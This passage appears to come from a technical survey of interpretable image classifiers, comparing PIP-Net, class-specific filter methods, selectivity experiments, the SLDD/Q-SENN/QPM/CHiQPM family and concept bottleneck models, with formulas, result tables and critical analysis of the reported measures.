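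An ordinary classifier averages each channel over all locations. Rotating the channels before averaging gives the same result as rotating the average, so an unrestricted final layer could undo the rotation, as in a plain linear bottleneck. This pooling instead uses each channel's highest and lowest values, which do depend on the rotation. Training can therefore find channels whose extreme values help classification, though the loss doesn't require these channels to match concepts. The sparsity also differs from PIP-Net's, because at most two locations per channel affect the result, but any number of channels can be active at the same location.

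On bird images, InfoDisent with ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 84.1%, close to both PIP-Net and the ordinary network. It also works on ImageNet, where it lowered the accuracy of three transformers by 0.1 to 2.0 points.

Struski and colleagues tested the explanations on 60 people per dataset. Each person saw a photo with explanations for the two most likely classes and had to choose which class the network had picked. They chose correctly 65% of the time for birds and 59% for ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%. Struski and colleagues cite earlier results on birds of 60% for PIP-Net and 52% for ProtoPNet. In the researchers' other study, people recognised 81% of the correct bird predictions as correct, but only 43% of the wrong ones as wrong. Explanations made of a few image patches apparently give people some idea of what the network decided, but do little to help them notice its mistakes.

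### Channels with several meanings

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compared PIP-Net with ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, a later variant that shares prototypes between classes. All three used ResNet-50 and a coarse 7 × 7 grid. PIP-Net had the highest accuracy on all four datasets, including 74% on birds, and its channels responded to more clearly separate places in the image. But Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the prototypes of all three models typically cover several body parts across the test photos, even when they look coherent in a single photo.

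Their consistency score for body parts was low for all three models, though slightly higher for PIP-Net. The score is difficult to interpret because it averages, over all body parts, how often a channel's region contains each part. If parts that never occur in the region count as zero, a channel that always marks exactly one of 15 parts scores only 1/15. Their example images are clearer evidence. The region a channel marks in a test photo often does not match the region it marks in the most similar training photo. The coarse grid probably makes this worse, since PIP-Net normally uses 28 × 28 locations with ResNet-50.

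The comparison also suggests that PIP-Net's code was not close to one-hot in these networks. A strict one-hot code could activate at most 49 channels on a grid of 49 locations, but Schlinge and colleagues counted an average of 68 channels per bird photo that reached at least a tenth of the strongest channel's value. Some locations must therefore have split their output among several channels. Nauta and colleagues' main results do not include a test with argmax in place of the softmax, so it is unclear how much the original PIP-Net relies on this splitting.

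In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) asked people whether PIP-Net's channels have a single meaning. They grouped each channel's patches by similarity and picked the ten channels with the most dissimilar groups. Eighteen people judged 92% of these bird channels inconsistent. The figures were 86% for cars and 71% for pets. These were the worst channels by this criterion, so the percentages do not describe PIP-Net as a whole.

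The ten bird channels still had an average purity of 0.84, so about eight of ten patches contained the same body part. A channel can therefore have high purity even when people easily notice that it mixes concepts. For example, one channel combined throats and heads of different colours, and a single patch can contain both parts because they are close together.

Michalski and colleagues address the problem with YoursProtoP, which splits a channel. They copy the channel and its class weights, and a person sorts its patches into two concepts. Training then adjusts only the two copies, so that each responds to one concept and neither responds to other patches. The softmax helps because raising one copy's activation on a patch lowers the other's. After ten splits, purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. People judged 88% of the split bird channels more consistent than before.

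Splitting works less well when people disagree about the concepts. For pets, two people sorted the patches the same way only about half the time, perhaps because some channels mixed more than two concepts. On artificial birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased. YoursProtoP can therefore repair a few bad channels, but a person still has to find them and decide which concepts they should represent.

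### Explanations that mislead

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, question whether example patches show what a prototype means. In ProtoViT, a vision transformer that compares photos with stored prototypes, they replaced the bird prototypes with patches from car photos. After further training, the best version identified 85.7% of the birds, down from 87.2% with the original prototypes. Another, slightly less accurate version gave explanations that matched a bird's eye with a headlight, and blue parts of birds with blue parts of cars. The network can evidently treat patches as similar when people would see little in common.

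Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge that this manipulation doesn't work on PIP-Net, which has no stored prototypes. But people also interpret its channels by looking at example patches, and they may identify the wrong common feature. If ten patches show red throats, the channel might respond to the colour, the texture or the surrounding shape.

Baniecki and Biecek also manipulated PIP-Net models for skin photos and bone X-rays during training, so that a small mark in the image changed most of the diagnoses while the explanations could still highlight ordinary-looking regions. Such failures matter in medical use, and *MedicalPatchNet*, for instance, includes PIP-Net in work on chest X-rays. The attack shows that a plausible explanation does not prove that the network used only the highlighted regions, and for the reasons a person would assume. Because the attack requires control over training,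 it does not show that an unmodified PIP-Net gives false explanations.

PIP-Net can in principle reject an unfamiliar image by giving every class a score near zero. Nauta and colleagues trained a network on pets and set thresholds so that it accepted 95% of pet photos. It accepted only 0.9% of car photos and 12.9% of bird photos. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce such results with their medical models, which accepted about 65% of bird photos. The two groups used different training images, so their findings do not directly contradict each other.

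PIP-Net may fail to abstain on an unfamiliar image, because the softmax forces the channel values at every location to add up to 1 even if no channel fits. All class scores stay near zero only if the softmax output is spread thinly over many channels or goes to channels without class weights. If an unfamiliar patch strongly activates a throat channel, PIP-Net still treats it as a throat.

### Doing without the additional losses

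Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, criticise PIP-Net for needing two training phases and two additional losses. OPAL keeps the softmax over channels and the max-pooling, but trains in one phase with only a classification loss. It assigns each class a fixed set of channels. After pooling, it scales the vector of channel values to length 1 and compares it with a fixed target for each class. With three channels per class, the target is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 in that class's channels and 0 elsewhere. A photo that activates only one of these channels has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the target, while a photo that activates only these three, equally, has a similarity of 1. Carretero and colleagues report higher accuracy than ordinary networks and leading results among interpretable models on most of five datasets.

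Carretero and colleagues argue that the competition makes the channels pick out different parts, because one location cannot fully activate several channels. However, the loss does not require this. If the three channels each had a value of 1/3 at every location, the pooled list would still match the target perfectly after scaling, although the channels would not distinguish any parts. PIP-Net's alignment loss would penalise such an even split by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The example images from Carretero and colleagues show separate parts, so training seems to reach better solutions. But each channel serves only one class, so two species with the same red throat need separate throat channels.

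## Filters assigned to single classes

OPAL fixes in advance which channels belong to which class. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) let the network learn this assignment. They want each filter in the last convolutional layer to respond to only one class, or a few. A filter is the set of weights that produces one channel. The one-hot constraint therefore applies to the link between a filter and the classes, and many channels can still be active at any one location.

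### A gate for each class

A matrix G describes the assignment, with a row for each class and a column for each filter. Its entries lie between 0 and 1, and ideally every column is one-hot. During training, images take either a standard path, where all channels reach the classifier, or a gated path, where the network first multiplies each channel by its entry in the row of the image's true label. This multiplication switches off the filters unrelated to that label.

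Gradient descent cannot search through one-hot columns, and several classes often share a feature. Liang and colleagues therefore require only that the largest entry in each column is 1, and penalise the sum of all entries, ‖G‖₁, when it exceeds a limit g:

loss = CE(y, ŷ) + λ₁ · CE(y, ŷ_G) + λ₂ · d(‖G‖₁, g)

CE is the usual classification loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the true class y. The standard path produces the prediction ŷ, and the gated path produces ŷ_G. The function d is zero up to the limit g.

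Suppose there are three classes and six filters, and filter 3 responds to fur:

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 | Filter 5 | Filter 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate for cat | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate for dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate for car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation on a cat photo | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the cat gate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

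The classifier adds up filters 1 to 3 for cats, 3 and 4 for dogs, and 5 and 6 for cars. On the standard path, the scores are 3, 2 and 0, giving cat a probability of 71%. On the gated path, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the probability is 67%. If column 3 were one-hot, the cat gate would remove fur completely, and the probability would drop to 58%. Training could then reduce the loss by making filter 2 respond to the fur of cats, which would leave the network with two fur filters, one for cats and one for dogs.

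The gated path gives weak gradients because it blocks most channels, so Liang and colleagues alternate between the gated and standard paths during training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, they use the gate in one of every three passes through the data. After training, the network uses only the standard path and needs no label.

Class separation is measured by the mutual information between a filter's average activation and whether the image belongs to a given class, taking the highest value for each filter and averaging over filters. On CIFAR-10, this score rose from 0.112 to 0.160, out of a maximum of 0.325 for ten equally common classes. Accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 91.7% for the ordinary network. On photos of six kinds of animals, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2%.

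On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8%, although Liang and colleagues conclude that their method does not sacrifice accuracy. The network has 512 filters for 1,000 classes, so with one-hot columns at least 488 classes would have no filter. The reported mutual information scores for ImageNet, 0.551 without the gate and 0.626 with it, cannot follow from the definition applied to all classes, because knowing whether an image belongs to a particular class out of 1,000 equally common ones provides at most 0.008 units of information.

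Removing filters gives clearer evidence of separation. When Liang and colleagues removed the filters assigned to planes, the CIFAR-10 network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network still recognised them after losing the 10% of filters that planes activated most. The test shows that the network needs these filters to recognise planes, but not whether the filters detect wings, sky or whole planes.

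### Clusters and a second pathway

*PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the gate with random draws. Its matrix contains the probability that each filter belongs to each class's cluster. For every image, the network draws a 1 or a 0 for each filter and multiplies the channels by the results, so a filter with a probability of 0.9 for cats stays on for about nine in ten cat photos. The same classifier labels the image twice, once from all channels and once from the cluster alone, and training minimises both errors, with double weight on the second. To compute gradients, training treats each draw as if it were the probability.

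Using the true label to choose the cluster reveals that label to the classifier. If only the cat cluster is on, the classifier can predict "cat" whatever the channels contain. Guo and colleagues found that the second pathway's loss then quickly fell to zero. They instead sample a class from the first pathway's predicted probabilities and use that class's cluster. The gated path of Liang and colleagues uses the true label, so it allows the same shortcut.

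Guo and colleagues measured accuracy with all filters, with only the cluster for the class, and with all filters except that cluster. For the ordinary network, they assigned filters to clusters at random. These are the results for ResNet-18:

| Images | Classes | Network | All filters | Cluster only | Without cluster | Mutual information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Ordinary | 95.2% | 58.8% | 95.0% | 0.191 |
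| CIFAR-10 | 10 | PICNN | 95.1% | 94.8% | 33.3% | 0.243 |
| STL-10 | 10 | Ordinary | 89.5% | 77.8% | 89.4% | 0.148 |
| STL-10 | 10 | PICNN | 89.6% | 89.3% | 65.7% | 0.224 |
| PASCAL VOC animals | 6 | Ordinary | 78.2% | 76.9% | 78.1% | 0.203 |
| PASCAL VOC animals | 6 | PICNN | 80.0% | 79.8% | 63.9% | 0.246 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Ordinary | 75.5% | 3.9% | 75.3% | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | PICNN | 72.4% | 70.7% | 13.1% | 0.026 |
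| TinyImageNet | 200 | Ordinary | 61.9% | 1.0% | 61.9% | 0.010 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | PICNN | 55.5% | 51.4% | 8.2% | 0.017 |

With six or ten classes, PICNN matches or beats the ordinary network, but it trails it by 3.1 points with 100 classes and 6.4 with 200. One would expect this if many classes need the same features and each has to learn them separately, though the experiments do not isolate this cause.

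The clusters are less exclusive than the CIFAR-10 result suggests. With EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, PICNN still classified 87.3% of the animal photos correctly without the relevant cluster. The mutual information score can also stay almost the same when exclusivity changes greatly. When Guo and colleagues replaced their random draws with a noisy softmax at a temperature of 0.01, the score on CIFAR-10 only fell from 0.243 to 0.240, but accuracy without the cluster rose from 33.3% to 91.0%, so the remaining filters were enough to classify most images correctly.

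Guo and colleagues also retrained the method of Liang and colleagues with ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, it reached 83.0% accuracy and a mutual information score of 0.132, both lower than the ordinary network's. In the original experiments, the method had slightly better accuracy and a higher score than the ordinary network. The two groups used different networks and training settings, so the gate may be sensitive to these choices.

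### Filters for object parts

A filter that responds only to cats may still mix heads, legs and tails. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, add a loss that ties each filter to one part of one kind of object, without part labels. The loss for filter f is the negative mutual information between its activation maps X and the possible part locations Ω, which include "absent":

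Loss_f = −MI(X; Ω)

Zhang and colleagues measure how well each map fits a set of templates, one for every location and one for "absent". Ignoring a constant factor, the template for the centre of a 3 × 3 map is roughly 1 at the centre, −0.33 beside it and −1 in the corners. Multiplying the map by the template at each position and adding up the results gives the fit. An activation of 3 at the centre alone has a fit of 3, but a second activation of 3 in a corner reduces the fit to 0. The template for "absent" is −1 everywhere, so any activation reduces the fit.

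Each filter belongs to the class whose images activate it most. The loss rewards a single peak on images of that class and no activation on other images. A mask layer then suppresses activations far from the strongest location.

For the part-interpretability score, Zhang and colleagues count how often a filter's strongest activations overlap a given part with an IoU above 0.2, among images that contain the part. They keep each filter's best part and average over filters. For networks that distinguish six kinds of animals, they report:

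| Network | Part score, ordinary | Part score, part filters | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, part filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.723 | 0.897 | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| VGG-M | 0.502 | 0.734 | 81.9% | 88.0% |
| VGG-S | 0.435 | 0.601 | 78.2% | 86.1% |

The networks with part filters have an extra convolutional layer, which may explain some of the accuracy gain. The ordinary networks were more accurate when the task was to separate one kind of animal from random images. The parts are also coarse. For example, a bird's head includes its beak and eyes, and its torso includes the neck and wings.

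The mask layer accounts for some of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the distance between a filter's peak and fixed points such as the head varies across images. In AlexNet, this variation was 0.136 with an ordinary extra layer, 0.089 with the mask alone and 0.088 with the mask and the loss. The loss did concentrate the activations, raising the share that fell within the mask's range from 37% to 57% in VGG-16.

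These filters specialise in a class as well as a part, because Zhang and colleagues assume that two classes share no parts. They argue that the eyes of dogs and cats look different in context. The assumption is less plausible for the wheels of cars and vans. The part score does not test this assumption, because it uses only images of the filter's own class. A dog-head filter that also responds to cat heads therefore gets no lower a score. Many filters for one class can also respond to the same part. In a network for recognising horses, 75% of the filters that Zhang and colleagues named responded to the torso.

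### Raising and lowering class selectivity

If class-specific channels were useful in themselves, making channels more class-specific should help a network, or at least not harm it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing selectivity during training. They average each channel over all locations and all images of a class, and define its selectivity as

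SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the average for the class that activates the channel most, and μ_rest is the average for the other classes. A channel with averages of 0.9 for dogs and 0.3 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The training loss becomes

loss = CE − α · (average SI)

A positive α raises selectivity and a negative α lowers it. The average covers all convolutional layers. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting and obtained these results when lowering selectivity:

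| Network and images | Selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1% lower |

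Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks, even at the weakest setting. ResNet18 fell to about 25% at α = 5.

A network could avoid the penalty by rotating class information away from individual channels, so Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, although it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. They also checked whether raising selectivity harmed ResNet20 by leaving channels permanently inactive. Using a different activation function reactivated all these channels but did not restore accuracy.

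These results seem to conflict with PICNN, which separates classes without losing accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, PICNN constrains only one late layer, while the main experiments of Leavitt and Morcos changed all layers. They also report similar results from changing only the last three layers, so depth alone may not explain the difference. PICNN also starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, and the timing of the constraint matters. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that penalizing selectivity in the early and middle layers of ResNet-50 harmed learning only if the penalty began in the first pass through the data. Raising selectivity during this period did not help. In the last group of layers, which had no penalty, removing the most class-selective channels did more damage than removing random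 ones.

### A channel for a class or for a concept

Selectivity for a class is different from selectivity for a concept, so the experiments of Leavitt and Morcos do not show that channels for single concepts are harmful. Among ten kinds of scenes, three of which contain beds, a perfect bed detector with an average activation of 1 in those three and 0 in the others would have a class selectivity of only 0.64. A channel that responds to beds, lamps and curtains, but only in bedrooms, would score higher, at 1, even though it responds to three concepts. A penalty on class selectivity could therefore leave the bed detector largely intact, or even encourage it.

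Real networks contain such shared detectors. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit whose removal lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for some scenes, including youth hostels and bedrooms, where detecting beds is important. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) concludes that units break scene classes down into visual concepts that matter for each class. A layer whose filters are each strictly assigned to one class cannot contain a shared bed detector.

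The two properties can also occur together, as PIP-Net's channels for pet breeds suggest. Researchers could test whether increasing one reduces the other by training networks with different values of α and using Network Dissection to count the concepts in each. No one seems to have tried this in 2025 or 2026.

Some recent work measures concepts separately from classes. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether a single visual feature explains all the images that most activate a unit, whatever their class. *ConceptTracer* (2026) measures how strongly a unit is associated with a concept and, separately, how specialised the unit is for that concept, defined as the concept's share of the unit's associations with all listed concepts. This share tends to be higher when the list is short, so calling a channel specific to one of ten classes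 is a weaker claim than calling it specific to one of 700 concepts.

Other work still treats classes as the concepts. Hesse and colleagues split a mixed channel according to the two classes it matters for. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), one filter has a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats, so strengthening it to change a prediction to "cat" can make "dog" more likely instead. Using only filters whose strongest class was the target raised the success rate of such changes from 58.9% to 76.3%. Class labels are useful for steering predictions, even if they do not reveal what the filters detect.

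*Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (Loverich, 2026) assigns a class to every filter in every learned layer, mainly to train networks without backpropagation. Each filter still receives the outputs of all filters in the previous layer, including those assigned to other classes. A truck filter can therefore use the output of a car filter that detects wheels, which may reduce the need to learn shared parts twice. But the car filter then helps detect trucks too, so its assigned class no longer fully describes its role.

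## Classifying with fewer channels

A network that reserves each channel for a single class needs at least as many channels as classes, but a network whose classes share channels can use far fewer. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five channels out of 50, so 50 channels are enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a different set of five. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) introduces a classifier based on this principle, the SLDD-Model (Sparse Low-Dimensional Decision). It cuts the last layer of ResNet-50 from 2,048 channels to 50 and uses an average of five per class, because people can consider only about seven things at once. The group later developed it into three other models, Q-SENN, QPM and CHiQPM.

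In these models the last layer is narrow and the classifier has few non-zero weights, but any number of channels can be active at a location, each with a graded value. Fifty such channels can therefore carry much more information than the 20 or so one-hot channels that were almost enough for street scenes.

### Selecting the channels

Norrenbrock and colleagues build the SLDD-Model in four steps:

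1. They train an ordinary network and average each of its 2,048 last channels over all locations, so that every photo gives 2,048 numbers.
2. They fit a linear classifier to these numbers with a strong penalty on its weights, and relax the penalty until a new channel receives non-zero weights. They keep this channel and repeat the procedure until they have 50.
3. They fit a classifier to the 50 channels alone and choose a version with an average of five non-zero weights per class.
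4. They fix these weights and train the rest of the network further, so that the channels adapt to their classes.

The fourth step, additional training, raised ImageNet accuracy from 44.8% to 72.8%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. This step also changes the channels, so a description of a channel in the original network may no longer fit.

As Norrenbrock and colleagues reduced the number of channels, accuracy fell slowly until a point that depended on the image collection, then steeply. Limiting only the number of weights per class was not enough to make classes share channels. When all 2,048 channels remained available, the networks used 719, many of them for only one class each. With 50 channels and five per class, each channel serves an average of 20 of the 200 bird species in CUB.

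If a class depends on only five channels, it wastes capacity when several of them respond to the same thing. The SLDD-Model therefore adds a diversity loss when training the ordinary network. Let m_l be the activation map of channel l, f_l its average, and w_l its weight for the predicted class. Each location (i, j) then gets the value

ŝ_{l,i,j} = softmax_{i,j}(m_l) · (f_l / max f) · (|w_l| / ‖**w**‖)

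and the loss is

L_div = −Σ_{i,j} max_l ŝ_{l,i,j}

The softmax runs over locations, not over channels as in PIP-Net. Suppose two channels have equal activity and equal weights, and each responds at a single location. Each then has a value of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 there. The loss is −0.71 if both respond at the same location, because only one of them counts, and −1.41 if they respond at different locations. On CUB, the diversity loss raised the accuracy of the 50-channel network from 83.4% to 84.0%.

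Channels that respond at different places can still have more than one meaning each. A channel could respond to red eyes on one species and webbed feet on another without ever overlapping the other channels. The loss also disadvantages colours, since a channel for "black" has to cover most of a black bird.

### Equal weights

*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) allows only three relations between a channel and a class: positive, negative or none. It keeps the largest weights, replaces them with +α or −α, and repeats the fitting and the additional training several times. A channel with unrestricted weights can have a large weight for one species and small ones for 19 others, which makes it nearly a detector for that species. When the weights are equal, a stronger activation raises the scores of all species with a positive relation to the channel by the same amount.

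On CUB, equal weights reduced the most important channel's average share of a decision from 47% to 30%, where five equal contributions would give 20%. But the channels matched the birds' labelled attributes, such as a red wing, less well. Norrenbrock and colleagues measure this match as the difference in a channel's average activation between photos with and without an attribute, divided by the channel's overall average. The score for the best attribute fell from 3.1 to 2.2. Channels can therefore become less specific to a class while becoming harder to match with a named concept.

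Q-SENN also relies less on backgrounds. In TravelingBirds, a version of CUB, each species has its own kind of background in the training photos but not in the test photos. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped from 86.7% on CUB to 39.4% on TravelingBirds, while Q-SENN's dropped from 85.9% to 67.3%. With so few channels and weights, Q-SENN has less room to encode features that only happen to appear with a species.

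### Choosing channels and classes together

Selecting channels one at a time can miss a better combination. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, instead select the channels and assign them to classes in a single optimisation problem. The variable s_d is 1 if the network keeps channel d, and w_{c,d} is 1 if class c uses it. The problem is to maximise

Z = Σ_c Σ_d a_{c,d} w_{c,d} s_d − Σ_d Σ_d′ r_{d,d′} s_d s_d′ + Σ_d b_d s_d

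subject to three conditions:

- Σ_d s_d = 50, so the network keeps 50 channels.
- Σ_d w_{c,d} s_d = 5 for every class c, so each class uses five of them.
- Σ_d w_{c,d} w_{c′,d} s_d < 5 for every two classes c and c′, so no two classes use the same five.

The number a_{c,d} is the correlation between channel d's activation and whether a photo shows class c. The first sum therefore favours channels that predict their classes. The number r_{d,d′} is high if channels d and d′ have similar correlations with all the classes, so the second sum penalises redundant channels. The bias b_d favours channels that respond in a small area. After solving the problem, Norrenbrock and colleagues fix the assignment and train the channels to fit it. Each class's score is then the sum of five channel values.

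For 200 classes and 2,048 channels, the problem has 411,648 yes/no variables. Norrenbrock and colleagues relax some conditions and add them back only where a solution violates them. Solving it this way usually takes less than four hours for the bird photos. A three-day search found solutions with a 0.5% higher Z, but the resulting networks were 0.1 points less accurate, so the objective is only an approximate guide to network quality.

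The assignment makes classes easy to compare. In one QPM network, Dobermans and Rottweilers share four channels and differ only in the one that responds to the head. The network can confuse the two breeds when the head is hidden. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) makes such pairs more common by requiring at least 100 of them among the 200 bird species. It also sets negative channel values to zero and adds a loss that raises the channels of the correct class relative to the others. This loss cut the share of channels active for a bird photo from 40% to 22%, or about 11 of 50, without lowering accuracy.

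CHiQPM comes close to the ordinary ResNet-50. These are the results with the same network and image preparation:

| Model | Channels used | Channels per class | Accuracy on CUB | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 76.1% |
| Sparse classifier without further training | 809 (CUB), 1,627 (ImageNet) | 5 | 78.0% | 58.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 | 84.5% | 72.7% |
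| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 85.1% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | 50 | 5 | 85.3% | 75.3% |

Cutting the last layer by 98% therefore lowers accuracy by about one point. On CUB, the four models differ by less than a point, so the sophisticated optimisation adds little accuracy at this size. It helps more when there are fewer channels. With 20, QPM scored about 1.5 points higher than the group's earlier models.

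### General and distinct, but still mixed

Norrenbrock and colleagues evaluate the channels with several measures:

- Class independence is 100% minus the largest share of a channel's activation that comes from a single class, averaged over channels.
- Contrastiveness is high if a channel's activations fall into two separate groups, "on" and "off".
- Spatial diversity is high if the five most important channels respond at different places.
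- Structural grounding is high if species that people labelled with similar attributes also use similar sets of channels.

| Model (CUB) | Class independence | Contrastiveness | Spatial diversity | Structural grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.0% | 74.4% | 57.7% | 34.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 96.2% | 87.2% | 88.2% | 29.2% |
| Q-SENN | 95.5% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 23.4% |
| QPM | 97.0% | 96.0% | 90.1% | 47.9% |
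| CHiQPM | 94.1% | 99.9% | 88.1% | 75.0% |

None of these measures tests whether a channel has a single meaning. The ordinary network has the highest class independence, and a channel that responded equally to every photo would score 99.5%. A channel that responds equally to 20 species and not to the rest would score only 95% by the printed formula, although the CHiQPM paper gives 90%. High class independence therefore rules out detectors for single classes, but not mixed channels. Contrastiveness has a similar weakness, because a channel that is fully on for cats and cars and off for everything else gets a perfect score. CHiQPM's result is also near-perfect partly because its design sets inactive channels to exactly zero.

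Structural grounding is more informative about the classes. CHiQPM forces some species to share channels. It chooses species that the ordinary network treats similarly, without using the attribute labels. The score of 75% therefore shows that its groups of species agree fairly well with people's descriptions, but not that the shared channels represent the shared attributes.

Norrenbrock and colleagues state that QPM learns polysemantic channels, and the way it adds scores helps explain why. Suppose a channel for the red eye of the Bronzed Cowbird also responds to the webbed feet of a gull, and active channels have a value of 1. For a photo of the gull, the cowbird then scores 1, while the gull scores 5 from its own five channels. The second meaning hardly affects the prediction, so training does little to remove it. It would do more harm if the channel responded to a feature of a species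 that already shares four channels with the cowbird.

They therefore suggest that a channel may have one meaning among similar classes but several across the whole dataset. Their evidence, which they call anecdotal, comes from one red-eye channel. When they compared only Bronzed and Shiny Cowbirds, which share four channels, its activation rose by almost four times its average if the red eye was present. Across all species, the channel was far less sensitive to red eyes because it also responded to other things. If this pattern is general, an explanation such as "it differs from the Shiny Cowbird by its red eye" could be correct even though the channel has other meanings across the dataset.

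CHiQPM's additional loss addresses a related problem. When two species share four of five channels, ordinary training concentrates on the fifth. In an example with typical activations, the gradient for this channel was about 4,000 times as large as the gradient for the shared ones. Training then pushes the fifth channel to respond to anything that distinguishes the species, not just the eye. The additional loss spreads the training signal over all five channels and raised the match with labelled attributes from 3.0 to 3.8, compared with 1.9 for QPM.

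Mixing is worse on ImageNet, where each class uses five of the 50 channels and each channel therefore serves about 100 classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues name this as a limitation. Some activation maps also highlight the same part of the image regardless of the image's content, and spatial diversity fell from 64.1% with QPM to 42.9% with CHiQPM. The researchers did not test any of the explanations on people.

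Even so, the short class descriptions are useful when a feature such as a bird's red eye is hidden, because CHiQPM can return all species that share the channels it did find. When it returned every species with the same three strongest channels as its first choice, the set contained the correct species 91.6% of the time and averaged 2.1 species.

### Choosing concepts for each image

The number of channels in a layer can differ greatly from the number that matter for one image. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, reduce only the second number. They leave a trained classifier unchanged and look for directions in its last layer whose non-negative combinations reproduce the activations. Each direction counts as a concept, although nobody has named it. For every image, they measure the similarity p_k(x) between the activations and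 concept k, and pass it through a gate:

π_k(x) = max(0, p_k(x) − o_k)

The threshold o_k is learned and cannot be negative. If an image has similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 to three concepts with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the gate passes on 0.6, 0 and 0. A linear classifier then uses the remaining values. The training loss penalises both the gate's outputs and the classifier's weights:

loss = CE + λ_π R(π(x)) + λ_w R(W)

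The weight penalty R is mostly the sum of the weights' absolute values, which encourages exact zeros. During training, Schrodi and colleagues also switch off a random 20% of the concepts so that the classifier doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Without the accompanying penalty on the gate, each class would use few concepts, but together the classes would use nearly all of them.

| Images | Concepts available | Concepts used per image | Original accuracy | Accuracy with gate | Accuracy without gate or random switching |
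|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 21 | 80.9% | 79.0% | 79.6% |
| CUB | 200 | 81 | 76.7% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| Places-365 | 1,825 | 51 | 53.7% | 50.9% | 51.9% |

The gate removes over 99% of the concepts for an ImageNet photo and lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points. But the 3,000 concepts outnumber the 2,048 channels of the ResNet-50 they come from, so the layer is not narrow. A person would have to interpret all 3,000 to understand the whole classifier, compared with 50 in CHiQPM. On CUB, the pool of concepts is small, but each photo still uses 81, too many to take in at a glance.

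To support the claim that the concepts are meaningful, Schrodi and colleagues removed parts of photos. Removing the saw blade from a chainsaw photo made the photo much less similar to one of its concepts, and removing an ostrich's head and neck had much the same effect for two other concepts. These examples show that the concepts respond to those parts, but not that they respond only to those parts.

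BotCL, the method in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), learns a fixed number k of concepts together with the classification task. Each concept gets a value between 0 and 1 for every image, and the classifier uses only these values. Further losses encourage the values to retain information about the image and the concepts to differ from each other. The designer has to choose k before knowing how many concepts the task needs. If k is too low, some concepts must share a unit or go unrepresented, and if it is too high, several units can represent the same thing. Schrodi and colleagues also fix the size of their pool in advance. Larger pools gave them higher accuracy, so a designer could not choose the size from accuracy alone.

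*AnyBottle* (2026) adds concepts from a sparse autoencoder one at a time, keeping only those needed to reproduce the behaviour of a teacher network, instead of fixing the set in advance. This may give a more suitable number of concepts, but their clarity still depends on the autoencoder.

### Removing connections

Pruning deletes weights that contribute little to a network's output. A pruned network might have clearer channels because it is simpler, or it might mix concepts more because it has less capacity. Frankle and Bau (2019) tested both ideas on ResNet-50 in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*. They repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. After each round, they used Network Dissection to count the concept detectors among 2,048 channels in the last group of layers.

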